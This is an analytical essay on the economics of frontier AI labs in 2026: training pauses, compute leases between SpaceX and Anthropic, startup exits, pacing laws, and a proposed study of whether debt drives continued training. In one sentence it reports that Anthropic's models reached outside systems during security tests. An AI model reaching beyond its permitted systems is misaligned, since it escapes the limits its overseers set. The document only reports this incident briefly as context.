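In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's costs came to about $227 million a day. If 25 percent of that paid for capacity left idle by the September pause, the eleven-day pause wasted about $625 million, or 6 percent of the quarter's revenue. Leaving the same capacity idle for a year would waste about $21 billion, or half of OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A lab can therefore easily afford to stop for days or weeks, but stopping for years could ruin it.

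The real cost may have been lower, because OpenAI was so short of capacity that it was turning away new subscribers, and the chips that had stopped training could in principle have served them. But there is no report that OpenAI used its chips this way, and moving them may take longer than the pause lasted.

A pause also delays later models. If a model earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, and two pauses delay its release by a combined 25 days while the rival stays on schedule, it earns about $800 million less before the rival catches up. The loss would be serious but not fatal, and it would show up in revenue only months after the pause.

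### OpenAI's revenue before and after

Nearly all of both pauses fell in the third quarter of 2026, yet OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half from the quarter before, and its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue stayed at about 37 percent. By the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, but The Wall Street Journal reported that this was roughly the same as two months earlier.

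OpenAI's revenue rose quickly in the quarter when it was pausing training and stopped rising at about the time it resumed. This timing is weak evidence of how customers reacted to the pauses, because they could use the same models throughout. The pauses could have affected sales only later, by delaying new models. By then, OpenAI had also turned away new Pro subscribers and held back GPT-6.1 Astra over that model's own behavior, and Anthropic and Google had released strong competitors. There is no way to know what OpenAI would have earned that autumn if it had never paused.

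Anthropic is a poor comparison for OpenAI because it had slowed down too, though no agreement required it to. In the summer it found that its models had reached outside systems during security tests. In response, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training, according to 北京商报.

These pauses are good evidence that a lab with huge bills can stop briefly. They are weak evidence on whether a lab could survive a long stop alone, because nobody expected OpenAI to stay stopped, so customers had little reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI's leaders also wanted other labs to slow down with them. Siddiqui reports that Altman told employees in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in August for tools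 to coordinate such pacing across labs and countries.

### SpaceX's AI unit becomes a landlord

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, and later named its AI business Super Intelligence. A headline in The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere* describes the unit as having become an AI cloud firm. The unit's accounts support that description. Its revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That was more than the revenue from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

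SpaceX hasn't clearly left the frontier, though. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Grok among the unit's sources of revenue, along with computing leases and Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceX acquired. The revenue figures can't show how many chips still train new versions of Grok, because training earns nothing until a model is on sale. SpaceX could have cut training to free up capacity for leasing, or built extra capacity to lease and trained as much as before.

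Anthropic is by far SpaceX's most important tenant. It provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*. At the June price of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion over the quarter, half of the AI unit's revenue.

The contract grew quickly while remaining easy to leave. In May Musk described it as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that the two companies later filed:

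| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once all capacity is running |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

At the full price, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year in rent. SpaceX's AI unit spent $16.44 billion on chips, buildings and other investment in the third quarter, or about $66 billion a year at that pace. The rent would cover more than half of that investment, but SpaceX can't count on it beyond the spring of 2027.

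### Whether debt drove the change at SpaceX

Debt might have pushed SpaceX toward renting out its chips. xAI had borrowed heavily before SpaceX bought it, including $5 billion in mid-2025, and rent is a quicker and safer way to repay a loan than trying to build a Grok model that beats its rivals. If that was the reason, SpaceX would be an example of forced retreat, although it turned to its chips for income rather than to its existing models.

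The terms of SpaceX's chip lease to Anthropic don't look like something lenders asked for. Lenders generally want a tenant who has promised to pay for years, as Anthropic did in its chip lease of June 2026. Musk wrote of the SpaceX lease, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." If that is true, SpaceX wanted the freedom to raise the price or take its chips back, perhaps to train Grok. Musk had a reason to say so, because choosing a short lease sounds better than having to accept one. SpaceX had also told the US securities regulator that the 90-day exit was why it had not filed the contract.

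The order of events also counts against debt as the main cause. SpaceX was renting capacity to Anthropic by May and didn't borrow $40 billion to pay for chips until October, so the loan can't have caused the lease, though the rent may have helped SpaceX get the loan. According to 杨, Musk said lenders had nearly stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and he pointed out that SpaceX also had Starlink and its rocket launches. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was desperate for capacity and willing to pay more than SpaceX could earn by using the chips itself.

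Borrowing could matter more from now on. If Anthropic gave notice in January and in April stopped paying for part of the computing capacity it rents from SpaceX, SpaceX would still owe interest on its chips and would need another tenant. If it couldn't find one, it might use the chips to train Grok, since they would cost little extra to run. Debt would then have encouraged SpaceX to return to the frontier after rental income had drawn it away.

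SpaceX's shift did not reduce the compute available for frontier research either, because Anthropic is a frontier lab. If SpaceX trained less and Anthropic trained more on the same chips, the race continued with one fewer strong competitor. SpaceX also now profits from the race whether or not Grok does well. Musk's favorable response when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress is therefore a little surprising, since SpaceX could lose its largest customer in a slowdown.

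### Three startups that gave up frontier training in 2024

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all trained large models of their own, and each gave this up within about five months of the others. In each case a much larger company hired the founders and paid for a license to the startup's technology. The payments below are press estimates:

| Startup | Date | Who hired the founders | Reported payment | What was left |
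|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft | $650 million | A company selling AI tools to businesses |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon | $330 million | A small team building AI agents |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google | $2.7 billion | A chatbot service with about 20 million monthly users |

Money was a reason for at least two of the exits. Adept said that if it had kept building its own large models, it would have had to devote much of its attention to fundraising. Character.AI's interim chief executive said a few months after the Google deal that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a well-funded startup. But all three companies had raised money mainly by selling shares, so debt doesn't explain why they left. They could no longer expect investors to keep paying for models that grew more expensive every year. This supports the idea that a shortage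 of money can end a lab's frontier research, whether or not debt causes the shortage.

The staff mostly continued similar work elsewhere. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who went on to run its consumer AI business. Amazon hired most of Adept's team. Google hired only about 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees, but they included its founder Noam Shazeer, who became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. As at SpaceX, the labs' exits reduced the number of competitors but took few resources out of frontier research.

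Character.AI is the best example of a lab that left the frontier and kept its customers. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, running but limited its use and looked for business customers instead, and Adept had few customers to lose. Character.AI kept its huge audience as it began using more models built by other developers. Its users came to talk to invented characters, so they probably didn't care much whether the model was the best available. But most of them used the service for free, and it earned very little. Businesses that pay to write software with Anthropic's models care much more about a model's abilities than those users do.

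The labs that left the frontier also had far smaller computing bills. In 2023 Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips with CoreWeave. At a typical price of about $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $660 million, less than a fiftieth of Anthropic's June 2026 chip financing. Chips were so scarce in early 2024 that another company would have rented any that Inflection no longer needed. If Anthropic left the frontier with $900.9 billion of compute and lease obligations, a buyer would have to take over far larger contracts, which would cost much more than hiring the founders.

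## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A frontier lab might release a better model because it has bills to pay, as the lock-in explanation holds, or because it has customers to keep, as the rivalry explanation holds. If such a release is 95 percent likely under both explanations, observing one, or even ten more, gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

Debt and rivalry are hard to separate because they usually rise together. A lab with strong rivals orders more compute, so it owes more, and it also does more research. The most indebted labs would therefore tend to pursue frontier capability hardest even if debt had no effect on their decisions. The lock-in account also relies on rivalry, because a lab whose model nobody could match might pay its rent from that model for years. In the earlier payoff table for two labs, a lab acting alone continued regardless of how much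 it owed.

The most useful events change either a lab's finances or its competition without much changing the other. For example, lenders might raise interest rates while the lab's rivals remain as good as before, or a rival might stop training while the lab still owes the same rent.

### What each account predicts

In this table, a debt-free lab is one whose parent company can pay for its research out of profits, such as Google DeepMind.

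| Observation | Lock-in | Rivalry | Forced retreat | Joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute after borrowing costs rise | Indebted labs keep it up at least as well as debt-free labs | Debt makes little difference | Indebted labs cut it more | No prediction |
| Response to a rival's verified pause | Heavily committed labs keep training | Labs respond according to the customers they could win or lose | Labs short of cash take the chance to cut back | Labs can afford to pause too |
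| First restart during a joint halt | The lab with the heaviest bills | The lab that could win the most customers | A lab with plenty of cash, if any | Nobody restarts |
| Terms of financing contracts | They reward or require more capable models | They require payment and leave research to the lab | They limit research spending | They don't penalize a lab for stopping |
| Positions on pacing laws | Heavily committed labs oppose them more | Labs support them if rivals must obey too | Labs short of cash support them more | Heavily committed labs don't oppose them more |

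A rival's pause is the hardest of these to interpret. Rivalry could lead a lab to slow down, because it is in less danger of falling behind, or to speed up, because it can now take the rival's customers. Which labs slow down therefore matters more than whether any do. If one of three similar labs pauses and the other two both slow down, even though one is heavily in debt and the other is debt-free, rivalry explains it better than lock-in. If only the debt-free lab slows down, that favors lock-in.

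### Anthropic's delayed model

Anthropic came close to providing such a test on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial", because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay.

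No outsider is known to have verified the delay, so rivals had to take Amodei's word for it. They also had little time to respond before January. If OpenAI and Google both kept training, either lock-in or rivalry would explain it. If Google slowed down and OpenAI didn't, that would point more toward lock-in, since OpenAI depends much more on outside money.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, Parekh reports. Anthropic would owe the same rent during a 90-day wait whether the wait was voluntary or required by law, so debt alone can't explain why it would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. But Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment, and he may expect Congress to shorten whatever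 he proposes.

Investors didn't seem to think a delay would leave Anthropic unable to pay its bills. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, to $98.85, after falling below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because six weeks is a short delay for a company with five-year leases.

Earlier promises to slow down worried some startups that buy from the labs, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. The rivalry account predicts this worry, but it also predicts that worried customers will leave. Tracking the same customers' monthly spending at each lab would show whether they left.

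### What financing contracts reward

Researchers can check the prediction about contracts without waiting for a crisis. Lenders and suppliers that wanted more capable models could release money when a lab's new model passed a capability test. The known terms of Anthropic's largest supplier investments set other conditions. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute and expires thirty months after Anthropic's public listing. Anthropic could therefore borrow under it in 2028 while still selling a model from 2026, as long as Amazon had delivered the compute.

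Google's promised money depends on Anthropic's revenue, which could also come from old models if enough customers bought them. These terms therefore support a mild version of lock-in, in which a lab has to keep growing, but they don't show that it has to keep making its models more capable. A defender of lock-in would answer that no lab could meet the revenue targets without better models. It would help to see what happens when a lab misses a target. If Google paid anyway, the target would be putting little pressure on research.

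Suppliers have few other formal ways to push Anthropic toward more training. According to Anthropic's registration statement, its strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Suppliers could still threaten to charge more or deliver less. Companies often withhold contract terms from public filings, so a clause about model capability could exist without outsiders knowing.

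### Who supports pacing laws

If debt made slowing down ruinous, the labs with the largest commitments should fight pacing laws hardest. OpenAI and Anthropic have done nearly the opposite. In September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described how far OpenAI had moved toward wanting outside limits. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

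Support also comes from labs without large debts. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and that other AI leaders endorsed it. A lab's position doesn't seem to depend much on what it owes. This counts against a strong form of lock-in, but the other accounts can all explain it.

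In *AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实”*, the Chinese newspaper columnist 杜恒峰 (2026) thinks money is the deeper motive for slowing frontier development. He argues that cutting frontier training saves cash at once and lets a company whose growth is slowing tell investors that it is being responsible. If several labs slowed down together, it would look like a decision for the whole industry rather than a sign of one lab's weakness. He expected Google and Meta to keep investing because their main businesses are very profitable.

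If he is right, labs should ask for pacing mostly when they are short of money or their growth disappoints. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it was losing more than it earned. Anthropic fits only partly. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out in September, after monthly growth in Anthropic's annualized revenue fell from 56 percent in May to below 20 percent in July. His second appeared twelve days after the company priced its huge share sale.

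It is also hard to tell how strongly a lab supports a law. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than the proposed Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than no bill. Five weeks later, Amodei wrote in an essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A researcher who read only the draft would rate Anthropic's support for regulation much lower than one who read only the essay.

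Of the five principles that Mowshowitz lists from Amodei's second essay, three concern risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the labs. A company could accept all three without training any less. The other two are a speed limit on AI that improves AI and a provision for pacing the frontier, which a heavily committed lab would have reason to fear. Researchers should therefore score a lab's support for each clause separately and look at which amendments it lobbies for in private.

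### A study of research spending after a credit shock

The prediction about borrowing costs is the easiest to study because lenders pulled back sharply in autumn 2026. Researchers could compare how much each lab's research compute grew before and after the pullback, then check whether growth changed more at labs with heavier obligations (a difference-in-differences design).

For example, an indebted lab raises its research compute by 20 percent in the year after the shock, from 40 to 48 units, while a debt-free lab raises its own by 40 percent, from 50 to 70. Neither lab has cut its compute, but if both had been increasing it by 40 percent a year before the shock, the 20-point gap is an estimate of how much tighter credit slowed the indebted lab's growth in compute.

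Comparisons of labs' growth after the shock should account for their earlier growth, because they were not expanding at the same speed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and an average AI company both tripled their compute in the year after the shock, comparing their growth in that year alone would show no difference, even though OpenAI had slowed down.

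Labs don't divide neatly into indebted and debt-free, so it would be better to give each one an exposure score. The score could be the payments a lab has to make within a year divided by the cash and credit available to it. Anthropic's figures for the end of September 2026 give 70.7 / 146.6, or about 0.48. Researchers should really use figures from June, before the pullback could affect them, much as Li and Wang measured oil producers' debts before prices fell. They could then estimate

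g = a + bE + cP + e

Here g is the growth of a lab's research compute after the shock minus its growth before, E is its exposure score, and P is the competitive pressure on it, such as the share of its revenue from customers who also use a rival. The number a is the change common to all labs, and e covers everything else. If b is clearly negative, more exposed labs slowed down more, as forced retreat predicts. A value of b near zero fits rivalry, and a clearly positive one fits lock-in.

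### Available and missing data

Anthropic's accounts are the most useful. Parekh notes that the company's registration statement gives quarterly revenue and compute costs from the start of 2025 to mid-2026. By November 17, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic had also reported its third-quarter results and total commitments. SpaceX has been public since June and reports the revenue and investment of its AI unit. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle publish their capital spending and lease obligations.

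Suppliers' reports can fill some gaps. Amazon's latest report lists $8 billion of convertible notes that it bought from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. Registered investment funds that own shares in private labs have to estimate the value of those shares every quarter, which gives a rough record of investors' confidence in labs that publish no accounts.

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each lab had at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

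| Lab | Estimated H100 equivalents | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | A large Amazon campus and an internal OpenAI memo |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly two known data centers in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | A guess about how Google divides its chips |
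| Meta's AI lab | Roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates from mid-2025 |

The estimates are least certain for Google and Meta, the labs that would serve as the debt-free comparison. Both companies also use the same kinds of chips to recommend content and choose advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. Even with perfect data, the comparison would be imperfect, because Alphabet spent more than it took in that autumn and Meta hurried to raise money.

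Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI combine research with serving customers, and OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts. It may publish them when it sells shares to the public, which people expect in 2027. Until then, researchers have to rely on leaks and investor presentations.

Separating research costs from serving costs is a problem even at Anthropic. Kahn's figure for research costs in the first half of 2026 is almost 50 percent higher than the figure obtained by subtracting serving costs from the total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Researchers who used one definition before the shock and the other after it could find a large cut or increase in research spending that never happened.

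### Problems with the study

There are only about half a dozen frontier labs, so a striking pattern could easily be a coincidence. If three of six labs have heavy debts and debt has no effect on research, there is still a one in 20 chance that those three will be the labs whose research slowed the most, because there are 20 ways to choose three labs from six. If only two labs have heavy debts, the chance of a perfect match rises to one in 15. More quarters of data wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a lab's spending in one quarter depends heavily on its spending in the quarter before.

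The labs also chose how much to owe. A lab that expects its revenue to grow tenfold will sign bigger contracts than one that expects it to double, and it will also want to keep training when credit is tight. Its research would then hold up well after the shock because of its optimism, but the study would seem to show lock-in. Measuring debts before the shock doesn't solve this, because the optimism was also there before the shock. Obligations whose timing was partly luck would help. If two similar suppliers had borrowed in the same year, but one had to refinance in October 2026 and the other a year later, any difference between the labs they supplied would be more convincing evidence of the effect of debt.

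Companies keep many of these obligations off their balance sheets, and the totals they announce can mislead because some contracts, such as Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, are easy to leave. Researchers should calculate exposure separately from total commitments, commitments a lab can't cancel, and payments due within a year. They should be suspicious of any result that appears with only one of these measures.

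The long delay between funding and training causes more trouble. Because lenders release the money for the June 2026 chip deal in stages, Anthropic's compute would keep growing well into 2027 even if no lender had agreed to anything new since September. Purchases of short-term capacity should change within weeks, new long contracts within months, and research compute perhaps a year or two later. A study of research compute alone would probably miss the effect in early 2027, and by 2028 it would have to account for everything else that had happened. Lenders also returned within a couple of months, so the shock may have been too short to change much.

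Safety measures could make it look as if debt had forced a lab to retreat from frontier research. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources toward safety. Anthropic then delayed pretraining until January. Both labs are heavily committed, and their research could slow in late 2026 compared with Google's for reasons unrelated to lenders. OpenAI was also short of capacity in September, which gave it a reason to move chips from research to serving customers.

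If a lab cuts back its capabilities work, where its staff and chips go could help show whether it did so to save money or for safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which saves no money. A lab short of cash would be more likely to cancel future orders, rent out its chips or dismiss staff. This check would not work in every case, because a lab could have both motives, as 杜恒峰 suspects.

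### How much one result should change the odds

Someone with no idea which explanation is right could start by giving lock-in, rivalry and forced retreat a one-in-three chance each. The study might then find that indebted labs cut research more than other labs do. The assumed probability of this finding is 0.1 under lock-in, 0.3 under rivalry and 0.8 under forced retreat. The probability under rivalry isn't zero because indebted labs might cut research for other reasons.

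Because the three explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule amounts to dividing the probability of the finding under each explanation by the sum of the three probabilities, which is 1.2. The new chances are 0.1 / 1.2, or about 8 percent, for lock-in; 0.3 / 1.2, or 25 percent, for rivalry; and 0.8 / 1.2, or about 67 percent, for forced retreat.

If the study finds instead that indebted labs did not cut research more than others, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2:

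| Explanation | Starting chance | If indebted labs cut more | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | 33% | 8% | 50% |
| Rivalry | 33% | 25% | 39% |
| Forced retreat | 33% | 67% | 11% |

Comparing research cuts at indebted labs with cuts at other labs would provide strong evidence for or against forced retreat. But if indebted labs don't cut more, that would do little to distinguish lock-in from rivalry, because both predict it. Researchers would then need to know whether indebted labs had increased their research relative to others. An increase would favor lock-in, since rivalry gives little reason to expect one.

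The calculation also assumes that the study measures the cuts correctly. If safety pauses and other unrelated events had a 50 percent chance of producing the same finding whichever explanation was true, the probability of the finding would rise to 0.55 under lock-in, 0.65 under rivalry and 0.9 under forced retreat. The finding would then change the estimates much less, leaving lock-in at 26 percent, rivalry at 31 percent and forced retreat at 43 percent.

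Each of the three explanations may be partly right, at different times or at different labs. The percentages are best read only as estimates of what mattered most to these labs during this shock.

### Testing the joint-halt account

The joint-halt account doesn't belong in this calculation, because it concerns what labs would do if all of them had stopped. They never have, and what they do while racing is little evidence of whether a joint halt would last. When several labs grew more cautious in August 2026, Siegler compared the frontier to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. But he pointed out that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

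The joint-halt account can also be true along with any of the others. Rivalry could be why labs race today, and the same labs might be content with a halt that bound everyone. Giving the account a quarter of the starting odds would treat it as an alternative to explanations it doesn't contradict.

Researchers can test the assumptions behind the explanations by finding out how much capacity labs could cancel, how much customers' usage would rise if prices fell, and how much more customers would pay for a better model while the old one was still on sale.

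If Congress required every lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, researchers could see which labs asked for exemptions or broke the rule. Debt would be a likely reason why a longer halt might fail if these were mostly the labs with the largest bills, while competition would be the more likely reason if they were mostly labs close to overtaking a rival. But labs would keep training other models during the wait and would know when it ended, so their compliance would be weak evidence that they would comply with a halt of several years.

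An experiment with paid volunteers could cover a longer period. Volunteers would run imaginary labs for many rounds, starting from an agreed halt, and could restart whenever they liked. The researchers would assign large debts to some of them at random, so the most optimistic players would no longer tend to be the ones who owed the most. However, the stakes would be tiny compared with those of a real lab.
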